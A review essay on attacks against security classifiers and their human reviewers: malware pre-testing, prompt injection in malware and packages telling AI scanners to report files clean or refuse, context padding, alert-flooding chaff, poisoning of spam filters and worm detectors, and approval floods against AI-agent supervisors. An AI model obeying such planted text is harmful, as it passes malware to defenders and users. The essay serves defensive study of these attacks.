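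When an attacker tests malware in public, the service keeps his drafts and researchers can find them. A private laboratory avoids this. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes one that the British security company Sophos discovered. Its owner used AI tools to build a framework for developing malware and testing it against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor computers for suspicious behaviour. Sophos linked the activity to ransomware and data theft. It found the laboratory only because an unusual computer in a customer's network set off alerts about malicious files from a test directory.

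Pre-testing also makes attacks harder to distinguish from concept drift. In Saul and colleagues' tests, the F1 score of a conventional detector fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. They attribute such declines partly to authors who adapt their malware to current detectors. If they are right, some of what an operator spends on routine retraining goes to countering evasion, but the falling score doesn't show how much.

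### Text written for language models

Malware authors have begun to use prompt injection against the language models that help security companies check suspicious files. It can work because the model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, counts 84 malware samples from four families that contain text addressed to AI tools. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected them between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI tools, describes the script as only a harmless calculation, but the script contains no such calculation.

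In the 15 months after someone first uploaded the script to VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. These were separate programs whose writers had copied the text. Copying takes almost no effort, so an attacker may include the comment even if he expects it to fail most of the time.

These attempts usually fail. The most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs, and an average technique presumably does worse. That figure comes from tests rather than from customers' systems. In Cloudflare's controlled test, reassuring comments helped the attacker with some models and hurt with others.

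The attacker's comment has to be in plain language for the model to read, so a defender can search for it. If a model catches 90% of malicious scripts, and a comment gets 35% of the scripts it would have caught past it, the share that passes would rise from 10% to 41.5%. But if the defender also searches for such comments and finds more than about 76% of them, fewer than 10% of the scripts get through, and the attacker would have done better to leave the comment out. Fetterman advises defenders to design tools that treat text in a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

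The technology news site IT Brew recounts an earlier attempt, which the Israeli security company Check Point described in June 2025. The malware contained an instruction for AI security tools to report that they had found nothing, but the instruction failed on the models that Check Point tested.

Some attackers try to stop the model from answering. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The group had inserted a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon, a request that language models are trained to refuse. It apparently wanted an AI scanner to refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code, which downloaded further malware. As with the refusals in Cloudflare's test, this helps the attacker only if the scanning system lets through files that get no verdict. If the system sends them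 to an analyst instead, the comment draws attention to the attack. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences, but it is not evidence that the attempt succeeded.

ESET also collects similar cases from code packages that programmers download from public libraries. In one campaign, attackers placed false system instructions ahead of the malicious code, telling any model that read the package to report it as clean. In another case, the main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, before it reached the malicious script.

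Phishers have tried padding too, in a form resembling the oldest attack on spam filters. Sublime Security, an email security company, reported in May 2026 that phishing emails contained large amounts of harmless text in a font too small to see. One included a sportswear newsletter and another an entire romance novel. Luke Wescott, a threat detection engineer at Sublime, told IT Brew that he had counted a few dozen different cases in one week. He said, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine a situation in which it would.

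Padding may not work as well as it once did. Unlike a linear filter, which adds up word weights, a language model can in principle detect that a novel has nothing to do with a request for a password. A mail system can also remove hidden text before the model processes the message. Hidden padding would then fail Pierazzi and colleagues' requirement that an attacker's edits survive preprocessing.

### Why the record is biased

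Nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed, and successful evasions are the least likely to be noticed. Draganovic and colleagues studied a detector that sends only pages with middling scores to analysts and treats pages with low scores as legitimate. No analyst looks at a phishing page disguised well enough to get a low score, so researchers who study the review queue see mainly disguises that only partly worked.

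An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose 600 phishing pages are not blocked outright. Attackers used simple tricks on 500 of them and an algorithm that computes the most effective changes on the other 100.

| | All 600 pages | In the review queue | Passed without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tricks | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Computed changes | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Share with computed changes | 17% | 1.6% | 32% |

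Pages with computed changes make up nearly a third of the pages that reach users without review, but less than 2% of the queue. If researchers drew 100 pages at random from the queue, there would be a 13% chance that none had computed changes. Even if a few did, the researchers might not recognise them, because an algorithm can spread its changes over many pixels so that the page looks normal in a screenshot.

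The 9,000 pages from July 2022 cannot rule out more sophisticated attackers. Phishers' incentives are a better argument that such attackers are rare, because a phisher who can get a page past a detector by stretching a logo has little reason to try anything more elaborate. Given both these incentives and the pages researchers have examined, most phishers probably don't compute gradients.

Other collections can overstate what criminals do, because they can include samples that were never used in an attack. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way. The overwhelming majority were proofs of concept, security tests and researchers' own submissions. Only 12 of the samples, or 3%, had appeared on computers protected by the company's main endpoint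 product. The collection covers much more than text aimed at AI scanners, including malware that poses as a well-known AI product, and Palo Alto Networks sees attacks only on its own customers.

The same caution applies to the 84 samples from Talos. They are also few compared with all malware. Saul and colleagues cite a Microsoft figure of 4.5 million new malware files blocked every day in 2025. Talos searches for text addressed to AI tools and will tend to miss wording that its filters don't cover, so the number could be too low, and nobody knows by how much.

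Raff and colleagues found that many published cases of supposedly real attacks on machine learning did not meet their definition of "real-world". They required that the attack happen outside academia, to an organisation that did not want it, and that the attacker mean harm. Cases often failed because academics had carried out the attack without malicious intent, sometimes against a working product.

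Cisco, ESET, Sublime, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, so commercial interest also affects what they make public. A company gains attention by describing a new trick that it caught, but has much less reason to describe one that got past its product and harmed a customer. Tricks aimed at AI are also more newsworthy than ordinary disguised malware. These reports are therefore good evidence that attackers use a method, but poor evidence of how often they use it or how often it works.

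Ji and colleagues' collection avoids part of the problem because it came from outside reports and did not depend on any detector's score. But someone still had to recognise each page as phishing and report it, and the crawler never reached 61% of the addresses.

A provider could get a better estimate by having analysts check a random sample of the pages its detector passes, but this takes a lot of work when phishing is rare. If the 295 unreviewed phishing pages in the example were among a million pages that passed, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Analysts would have to check about 10,000 pages to find three on average.

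## Chaff: flooding detectors and the people who review alerts

Many alerts from security software go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's network. An analyst there decides whether each alert is a real attack. An attacker can exploit this without fooling the detector, by sending chaff that sets off so many alerts that the analysts never get to the important ones.

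### The arithmetic of an alert queue

In this invented example, a network produces a million events a day, and 100 of them are attacks. The detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.05%, so it flags 90 attacks and about 500 harmless events. Precision is 90 out of 590, or 15%. The analysts can review 600 alerts a day, so they see all 90 detected attacks.

Now an attacker sends junk that sets off 4,000 more alerts. Precision falls to 90 out of 4,590, or 2%. If the analysts still have time for 600 reviews and pick alerts in random order, the number of attacks they see is

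attacks seen = D × R / (D + F + C)

D is the number of detected attacks, F the number of ordinary false alerts, C the number of chaff alerts and R the number of reviews. The result is 90 × 600 / 4,590, or about 12. The detector's TPR is still 90%, but about 78 of the attacks it caught remain unread in the queue.

The low precision before the attack comes from the rarity of attacks. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that for this reason the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. He used Bayes' theorem to calculate the chance that an alarm is real:

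P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × TPR / (P(attack) × TPR + P(no attack) × FPR)

In Axelsson's example, two in every 100,000 log entries belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. In the journal version of the paper, Axelsson warned that the necessary rate may in some cases be unattainable. He was writing about ordinary false alarms, whereas chaff adds false alarms in a number that an opponent chooses.

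An obvious response is to raise the detector's threshold. Suppose this lowers TPR to 70% and FPR to 0.01%. The outcome depends on how the chaff scores:

| Threshold | Chaff alerts | All alerts | Precision | Attacks seen in 600 random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 590 | 15% | 90 |
| Original | 4,000 | 4,590 | 2% | 12 |
| Higher | 0 | 170 | 41% | 70 |
| Higher, chaff scores like ordinary false alerts | 800 | 970 | 7% | 43 |
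| Higher, chaff closely imitates attacks | 4,000 | 4,170 | 2% | 10 |

Raising the threshold more than triples the number of attacks the analysts see when the chaff is crude. If all the chaff scores above the new threshold, the analysts see slightly fewer attacks than before, because the detector discards 20 real attacks and no chaff.

Ranking the alerts by score could work much better or much worse than reviewing them in random order, which would show the analysts 12 real attacks that day. If only a tenth of the 4,500 false alerts outrank the real attacks, the analysts reach all 90 attacks within 540 reviews. But if the attacker imitates the most serious threats, and 600 pieces of chaff outrank every real attack, the analysts see no attacks that day.

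Grouping similar alerts may work best. If software can combine the 4,000 chaff alerts into ten groups, the queue shrinks to 600 items and the analysts can once again read every item. The attacker can respond by varying the chaff, or by making the real attack look like part of a group that the analysts are about to dismiss.

All of this assumes that an analyst who reads an alert judges it correctly. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this in a real security operations centre (SOC). Twelve employees judged whether alarms from their own workplace pointed to real security problems. They were right in 83% of cases, though they could hardly ever justify the decision correctly. If that 83% rate applied equally to true and false alerts, the analysts in the example would recognise about 10 of the 12 attacks and mistake about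 100 junk alerts for attacks. A sample of 12 people in one centre gives only a rough idea of the error rate.

### The tools that flooded Snort

Programs that produce chaff are more than 25 years old. Their main target was Snort, an open-source intrusion detector that compares network packets with a list of rules describing known attacks. Anyone can read the rules, so anyone can write a packet that matches one without attacking anything.

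Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, called this "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo. They built a tool that could imitate almost all of Snort's rules, enough for several hundred different alarms, and decided not to release it. They listed five uses for such alarms:

| Use | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Noise masking | Hides a real attack among many false alarms |
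| Misdirection | Forges the source, so that an innocent party appears to be attacking |
| Attack on evidence | Plants so many false alarms that nobody can rely on the detector's logs |
| Conditioning | Repeats a harmless action until the administrator ignores it, then uses it in a real attack |
| Statistical poisoning | Feeds false data to a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like |

The attack on evidence comes close to what MITRE later called integrity erosion, since the detector's output loses its credibility. Conditioning may be more practical. Administrators often write filters to suppress alarms that have proved harmless, so an attacker who provokes such a filter creates a lasting gap in detection. Patton and colleagues tested only whether their packets set off the alarms, with no administrators in the experiment, so the effects on people are predictions.

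At least three other groups had built similar tools. One, Stick, produced 450 alarms from random addresses within two seconds. At that rate, generating the 4,000 chaff alerts in the example would take about 18 seconds. The prospect of Stick's public release prompted warnings from the FBI and the US National Infrastructure Protection Center. Patton and colleagues were less concerned, because they expected a competent administrator to recognise such a crude flood. They worried more about a few well-placed false alarms. They wrote that it was difficult to say whether anyone was already using the method against real targets.

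Two years later, Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003), in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, used the same idea to test intrusion detectors. They first tried Snot, an existing tool that turns Snort's rules into packets. It set off the right alarm for only 528 of 1,212 rules (43.6%), because Snort's developers had changed the rules since Snot's release. Their own tool, Mucus, could read roughly 95% of the rules.

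In their tests, Mutz and colleagues also found a way to disguise a serious attack as a low-impact one, because the version of Snort they used stopped checking a packet as soon as one rule matched. In a ranked queue, the resulting alert would go to the bottom. It would count as a true positive because the detector flagged the attack, but with enough chaff above it, nobody would read it.

Both teams found a similar weakness in the chaff. A real attack over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, usually begins with a three-packet handshake between the two computers. Mucus sent its TCP packets without this handshake. A detector that tracks which connections exist can therefore ignore many of the false packets, as Patton and colleagues recommended. Traffic over protocols without a handshake remains harder to check.

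### What analysts mean by a false positive

Chaff does more damage when analysts are already busy. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools produced a large number of false alarms, which people had to check by hand. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measurement of any tool's precision.

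Many of the alarms that the interviewees called false positives were benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator who scans the company's network for weaknesses sets off the same alarm as an intruder. A more accurate detector would not remove such alarms, because the analyst needs to know who is scanning and why. Alahmadi and colleagues recommended alarms that are easier to interpret and give the analyst this kind of context, partly to reduce what they call alarm burnout.

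Squealing produces alarms of nearly the same type. The packet matches the rule, but there is no attack. An analyst who gets dozens of benign triggers a day may well mistake chaff for more of them and not suspect that somebody sent it on purpose.

For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from a real SOC over four years, an average of about 79,000 a day. In a presentation of the study, Yang (2024) identified the site as a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois with more than 17,000 users, and compared the alerts with 227 reports of real attacks. The alerts clearly far outnumber the attacks, but the ratio of reports to alerts is not the precision, because the reports go back 20 years and one attack can cause many alerts.

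At a site like this, 4,000 chaff alerts would add 5% to a day's total. If the analysts read a fixed number of alerts chosen at random, they would see about 5% fewer attacks, compared with 87% fewer in the invented example. So a modest flood does most harm to a team that was keeping up with its queue. To cut an overloaded team's detections by 87%, the attacker would have to add about 525,000 alerts a day. Stick could have produced that many in about 40 minutes.

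### When the junk enters retraining

Chaff can also damage the detector, because reviewers' decisions often become training labels. The detector may learn to flag ordinary inputs that resemble the chaff if reviewers label it malicious, or to ignore signs of a real attack if they label it harmless.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested the first of these outcomes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They attacked SpamBayes with spam full of everyday words, as in the first section's poisoning example. The filter's owner correctly labels these emails as spam.

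When such emails made up 1% of the training messages, or about 100 in a collection of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker didn't have to change any labels or break into anything, though the strongest version of the attack used a word list from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, to match the way people write.

A more focused version blocked one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in that message changed its classification 60% of the time. The proposed defence was to train the filter with and without each new message and reject any message that made the filter noticeably worse. This worked well against the emails full of everyday words, but it is harder to stop the focused attack this way because that attack does hardly any damage until the targeted message arrives.

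An attacker can also use correctly labelled junk to get malware past a detector. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise internet worms by looking for strings that appeared in every sample. Their attack works in four steps:

1. The attacker puts several irrelevant strings into every early copy of the worm.
2. The system treats these strings as part of the worm and builds a signature that requires all of them.
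3. The attacker leaves one string out of the later copies, which no longer match.
4. The system collects the new copies and learns a new signature, and the attacker drops the next string.

With enough irrelevant strings, the attacker can keep evading detection through many rounds of retraining. The defender has to retrain each time, while the attacker only has to delete one string. This is one of the clearest attack designs in the literature for forcing repeated repair, although its purpose was to let the worm spread. The researchers demonstrated it only in simulations and test implementations.

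### The altered ransomware on VirusTotal

ATLAS has one case record of a real incident that resembles this kind of attack. According to MITRE, McAfee's threat researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. All had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers found that the uploader had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one original file into many variants. Not all the variants would run, but antivirus products still classified them as the same ransomware.

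The record dates the incident to 2020 and lists the actor as unknown. It includes no references or motive, so it does not establish that anyone meant to poison a model, and a saboteur would presumably have taken more care to vary the compile time. The person may have been testing metame, comparing antivirus products, or checking which variants of their own malware got through, as in the pre-testing described in the previous section.

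The evidence of harm is also weak. An early draft of the record, in a code change titled *added VirusTotal case-study*, asserts that the altered samples "poisoned the dataset" used to identify the ransomware. Its evidence is that several vendors labelled files as ransomware even though most of those files would not run. But a broken copy of a ransomware program is still mostly ransomware code, so flagging it is not a serious mistake. Showing harm would require comparing a model trained with the variants to one trained without them, and counting the harmless files each flagged or the real ransomware each missed. The record has no such comparison.

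Even so, the route is plausible, because vendors and researchers do take labels from VirusTotal. McFadden and colleagues, for example, counted an Android app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. If a few engines label junk as ransomware and others copy the label, the error could spread. MITRE's entry *Erode Dataset Integrity* covers spoiling a dataset so that its users lose trust in it and waste effort on corrections. MITRE labels the entry only Demonstrated, so it seems not to regard the VirusTotal incident as a real-world case.

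### Email bombing

Real attackers flood people with junk, most visibly by email. In email bombing, an attacker signs a victim's address up for many newsletters and websites, which then send thousands of confirmations and welcome messages. If the attacker has just used the victim's credit card or changed the password on an account, the bank's warning is hard to find among them. Barreno and colleagues' example of the forged sender works similarly, with bounced mail flooding the victim's inbox.

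Spam filters have trouble with these floods because almost every message is legitimate. A newsletter from a real shop is not spam by the usual standards, and the filter is right to let it through. But the volume of such messages makes the inbox unusable, even though the filter's TPR and FPR may not change.

A flood of messages can also make people want help, which attackers then pretend to offer. In January 2025, Sophos reported on two groups that sent up to 3,000 messages in less than an hour to a few employees of a company. The attackers then contacted the employees over Microsoft Teams, posing as technical support, and tried to get remote access to their computers. Sophos connected the activity with ransomware.

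In mid-2025 Microsoft began adding a mail-bombing detector to Defender for Office 365, its email security product. The detector sends the flood of messages to the junk folder. Because the individual messages look normal, this kind of detector has to examine the pattern of incoming mail, such as a sudden rise in volume from many unrelated senders.

This makes the inbox usable again, but it can also hide the message that matters. Suppose a victim receives 3,000 junk messages and one warning from a bank. A filter that catches 98% of the junk leaves 60 junk messages in the inbox, and the victim could find the warning among them. But if the filter also mistakes the warning for junk in one attack out of 20, then in those attacks it hides the warning, as the attacker intended. A list of trusted senders would lower that risk if the bank is on it.

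### Floods of approval requests

People who supervise AI agents have a similar queue of requests for approval from the agents, and an attacker could fill it with trivial requests.

The nearest real case is a breach of Uber in September 2022. By Uber's account, an attacker who had a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in to the company's systems, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor refused at first but eventually gave one careless approval, which let the attacker in. No AI agent was involved, but the contractor had the same task as an agent's supervisor.

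With an agent, the attacker might not have to send the requests himself. A separate MITRE entry covers attacks that use prompt injection to make an agent run needless searches and tool calls. If each call required approval, a single injected text could flood reviewers with requests. MITRE presents the technique as a way to run up the victim's costs and labels it Feasible.

The danger is greatest where approval is the last safeguard. MITRE's ATLAS describes an exercise in which researchers hid an instruction on a web page and got Cursor, a programming tool with an AI agent, to propose a command that would steal passwords and similar secrets. Cursor asked the user for approval before running the command, and MITRE notes that this step could have stopped the attack. A user who gets 10 requests a day and reads each one properly is unlikely to approve the dangerous one. If he gets 400 and has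 time to read only 40, he has a 10% chance of reading it. Refusing the other 360 is safe but stops the agent's work, while approving them all lets the attacker's command run if it is among them.

### Is "Feasible" too low?

MITRE labels chaff Feasible, its lowest level of maturity. Email bombing and the Uber case don't fit the ATLAS entry very well, so they are weak evidence that this label is too cautious. The entry describes junk that raises an AI system's number of detections, but an email bomb consists mostly of messages that the filter correctly lets through. The Snort tools did raise the number of detections, on software that companies used, but Snort followed rules written by people and did not learn from data.

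The label is therefore defensible for attacks on AI detectors in the strict sense, but it is a poor guide for an organisation that wants to know whether somebody might flood its staff. Real attackers have overwhelmed people with messages and requests, and people reviewing alerts from an AI detector have no more time than those reviewing alerts from Snort.

The lack of reported floods is some evidence that they are rare, and stronger evidence than a lack of reports would be for evasion, because a flood is conspicuous and an attacker who sends one warns the victim. Most attackers who can get past a detector quietly would have no reason to do that. But 4,000 extra alerts at a centre that already gets 79,000 a day might look like an ordinary bad day, and analysts who are used to benign triggers may close them without asking where they came from. A slow campaign of well-placed false alarms, which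 worried Patton and colleagues most, would be even harder to recognise.

The label may start to matter more in practice. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, announced that ATLAS users can now filter techniques by maturity. A security team that filters for only the techniques seen in real attacks will not find chaff among them.

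## Studies of trust after a classifier fails

A company's "trust" in its spam filter might mean its opinion of the filter, what its staff do with the output, or its willingness to keep paying. These can differ, since a company can complain about its filter and still renew the contract. Researchers measure them in different ways.

| Meaning of trust | Usual measure | Loss of trust in a spam filter |
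|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A rating in a questionnaire | A user rates the filter 2 out of 5 |
| Use of the output | What people do after seeing the output | The user searches the junk folder every day |
| Continued purchase | Renewals, cancellations and spending | The company switches to another filter |

People who lose confidence in a classifier often can't cancel the contract for it. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that their tools raised many false alarms, but they were still working with those tools. Most experiments measure confidence and use in short sessions, with participants who haven't bought anything.

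### Choosing a forecaster after seeing it err

People may abandon a statistical model once they see its mistakes, even if they would make bigger mistakes themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five studies with 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants. In the main task, participants read the applications of real business students and predicted how well each student had done. A model made predictions from the same information. Four of the studies had the same structure:

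1. Some participants made practice forecasts and saw the correct answers. Others saw the model's forecasts and the answers, saw both sets of forecasts, or skipped this stage.
2. All participants chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their cash bonus in the next round. The person was usually the participant, but in one study it was somebody else.
3. They rated their confidence in the model and in the person from 1 to 5.

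In the remaining study, everyone saw both sets of forecasts. Two studies used a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers.

People's errors were larger than the model's in every comparison, by 15% to 29% in forecasts about the students and by 90% to 97% in forecasts about the states. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even so, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not.

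The table compares participants who saw both sets of forecasts with those who never saw the model's. The effect size, calculated from the paper's test statistics, is φ = √(χ²/N), where N is the number of people compared. When the two options are about equally popular, φ is close to the difference between the groups' shares, so 0.15 means roughly 15 percentage points.

| Task and human alternative | Effect (φ), everyone | Effect (φ), only those who saw the model win |
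|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| States, own forecasts | 0.12 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| States, own forecasts, larger repeat | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The effect was smaller in the task about states, where the model's advantage was much larger. People may have taken that advantage into account, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

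Confidence in the model also fell, averaging about 3.1 in the first study among people who had not seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly in only one of the four studies, although the human's mistakes were larger. These ratings did not fully explain people's choices, since most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model err. A survey of customers' confidence could therefore underestimate how many have stopped using a classifier's output.

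Participants also overestimated the model's accuracy. Those who had seen no forecasts thought it would get about 30 of the 50 states' ranks exactly right, but it got 6. Vendors who advertise near-perfect detection may disappoint customers in the same way.

These results support the claim that visible errors reduce trust, but a deployed detector differs from the model in two ways. Participants could always replace the model with a person, whereas few companies could sort all their mail by hand. Participants also saw the correct answer after every practice forecast, while a filter's users rarely find out about all its errors. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use an algorithm whose errors they don't see, and successful evasion often produces errors that users don't see.

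### Trust before the first error

People do not necessarily distrust algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants identical advice and varied only whether they described it as coming from an algorithm or from other people. Participants made an estimate, received the advice, and could then revise their estimate. The measure was

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

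If someone first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and changes the guess to 153, they have given the advice a weight of 50%. The last column shows Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 30% | 45% | 0.42 |
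| Predict the chart position of songs | 215 | 21% | 37% | 0.76 (from the t statistic) |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 26% | 38% | 0.44 |

In another experiment, 403 people did the airline task from the earlier studies without seeing any practice forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% based their bonus on the algorithm's, and 66% did so when the alternative was their own. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to prefer human advice.

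The two sets of results are compatible because Logg and colleagues tested people before they had seen the algorithm make any mistakes. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model's forecasts also tended to prefer the model or be indifferent. Users may therefore start with a good deal of trust in a new classifier and lose some of it when they see errors. But they do not always lose trust. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred the advice of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, after seeing it err.

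Professionals may begin with less trust. Logg and colleagues also compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and they ignored so much of the algorithm's advice that their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. If security analysts behave similarly, they have less trust to lose when a classifier fails, but they may already be ignoring correct alerts.

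### What a little control does

People accept an imperfect model much more readily if they can change its output. In the working-paper version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust a model's forecasts slightly, or replace up to half of them. Others had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. All participants knew the model's average error.

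| Task | Participants | Chose the model, no changes allowed | Chose the model, limited changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 73–76% |
| States' airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75–77% |
| Students' test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 68–71% |

The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In the last of these studies, 71% of participants chose the model when they could change each score by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% chose it when they could change each score by only 2.

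A fourth study, with 818 people, comes closest to testing trust after failure. Participants made 10 forecasts by an assigned method, rated the method, learned how large their errors had been, and rated it again. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied and less confident after learning of the errors, while those who could make changes showed no significant loss. When participants then chose a method for the next round, 30% of those who had been able to make changes left the forecasts entirely to the model, compared with 12% of those who had not.

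This suggests that a simple way to limit the damage from errors is to give users some control over the result. For example, a spam filter can let users rescue a message from the junk folder or add a sender to a trusted list. However, an attacker may be able to exploit the same controls, as with Cylance's list of trusted content or the alarm filters that worried Patton and colleagues. Nobody was trying to exploit participants' changes in the forecasting experiments, so user control probably helps less in a security product.

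### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Research on automated alarms distinguishes two ways people use a detector. Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means getting on with other work when there is no alarm. With a spam filter, a user who checks every message in the junk folder has low compliance, and one who suspects every message in the inbox has low reliance.

A rational user would base compliance on precision, and reliance on the share of unflagged inputs that are benign. The next table gives both measures for the hypothetical day of mail from the first section, with the same 500 successful evasions or 2,000 pieces of chaff.

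| Situation | Flagged messages that are spam | Unflagged messages that are harmless | What a rational user would reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.9% | 98.8% | Nothing |
| Evasion | 97.2% | 93.0% | Reliance |
| Chaff | 50.8% | 98.8% | Compliance |

In this example, evasion gives users a reason to check the inbox more carefully but hardly any to doubt the junk folder, while chaff has the opposite effect.

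Real people do not keep the two behaviours so separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures. After some practice, they worked through 80 trials, half of which included a failure. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and two had alarms that were right in only 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

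| Alarm | Response time when the alarm correctly signalled a failure | Ability to tell failures from normal trials (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds, on comparable trials | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

The false alarms reduced compliance. Students who got them took about four times as long to respond as those with the perfect alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first, and they did worse than students with no alarm. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose alarm missed most failures responded as quickly as those with the perfect one.

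Misses reduced reliance, as expected. When the alarm correctly stayed silent, students whose alarm missed failures agreed with it in 82% of trials, compared with 92% for students whose alarm was prone to false alarms. False alarms also harmed reliance. Students who received them tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm, even before the alarm had sounded in a trial. They seem to have watched the gauge unnecessarily. The two faulty alarms did not differ significantly in their effect on tracking.

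Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may come to regard the whole system as unreliable. If so, chaff could damage trust more broadly than evasion. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, also argues that false alarms reduce compliance by lowering trust. The experiment by Dixon and colleagues had only about eight students in each group, so its estimates are rough. Some other research has found that misses reduce compliance a little too.

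The error rates in the experiment are also closer to those produced by chaff than to those produced by evasion. In the false-alarm group, 56% of alarms were correct, close to the 51% in the chaff example. In the other group, nothing was wrong in 56% of the trials in which the alarm was silent. In the invented mail example, 80% of unflagged mail would still be legitimate even if all 2,000 spam messages evaded the filter. That figure is higher partly because spam is less common in the example than failures were in the experiment.

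Feedback probably made the misses more damaging as well. The screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student was right, so students soon learned about failures the alarm had missed. A company that installs undetected malware gets no such feedback.

### When an attacker caused the error

None of these experiments involved an attacker. Dietvorst et al. and Dixon et al. studied ordinary errors, and Logg et al. mainly studied people who had not yet seen any. The researchers did not tell participants that someone had caused a mistake on purpose, so the results don't show whether people react differently to evasion, which is a serious gap in the evidence for integrity erosion.

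Users who learn that an attacker caused a failure could trust the classifier more or less than they would after an ordinary error. A user who learns that a criminal spent weeks disguising a phishing email may blame the criminal and think no worse of the filter. But the user may also expect the criminal to do it again, whereas an ordinary error could have been bad luck. A company might be particularly worried if the attacker needed only a trick that anyone could copy.

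An experiment could separate people's reactions to accidental errors from their reactions to attacks. Researchers could show everyone the same filter making the same errors, then tell one group that the errors were accidental and another that an attacker caused them. They would record each person's confidence in the filter and whether that person kept using it. If 70% kept it after an accident and 60% after an attack, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group could receive no explanation, like most real users, who don't know why a message got through.

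### What practitioners worry about

Surveys of practitioners come closer to the people who run and buy classifiers, but they mostly cover attacks and defences rather than loss of trust. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. Twenty-five of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. The sample was small and included no startups, and the finding is about how prepared these organisations felt, not whether they had lost confidence after an attack.

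*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 practitioners about the attacks they had experienced and those that concerned them. Their concerns included unreliable decisions. Organisations that had been exposed to threats, or expected to become targets, had put more defences in place. This fits the idea that attacks lead to spending, but a survey taken at one time can't show that the attacks caused the spending. Firms that look harder for attacks may also find more of them.

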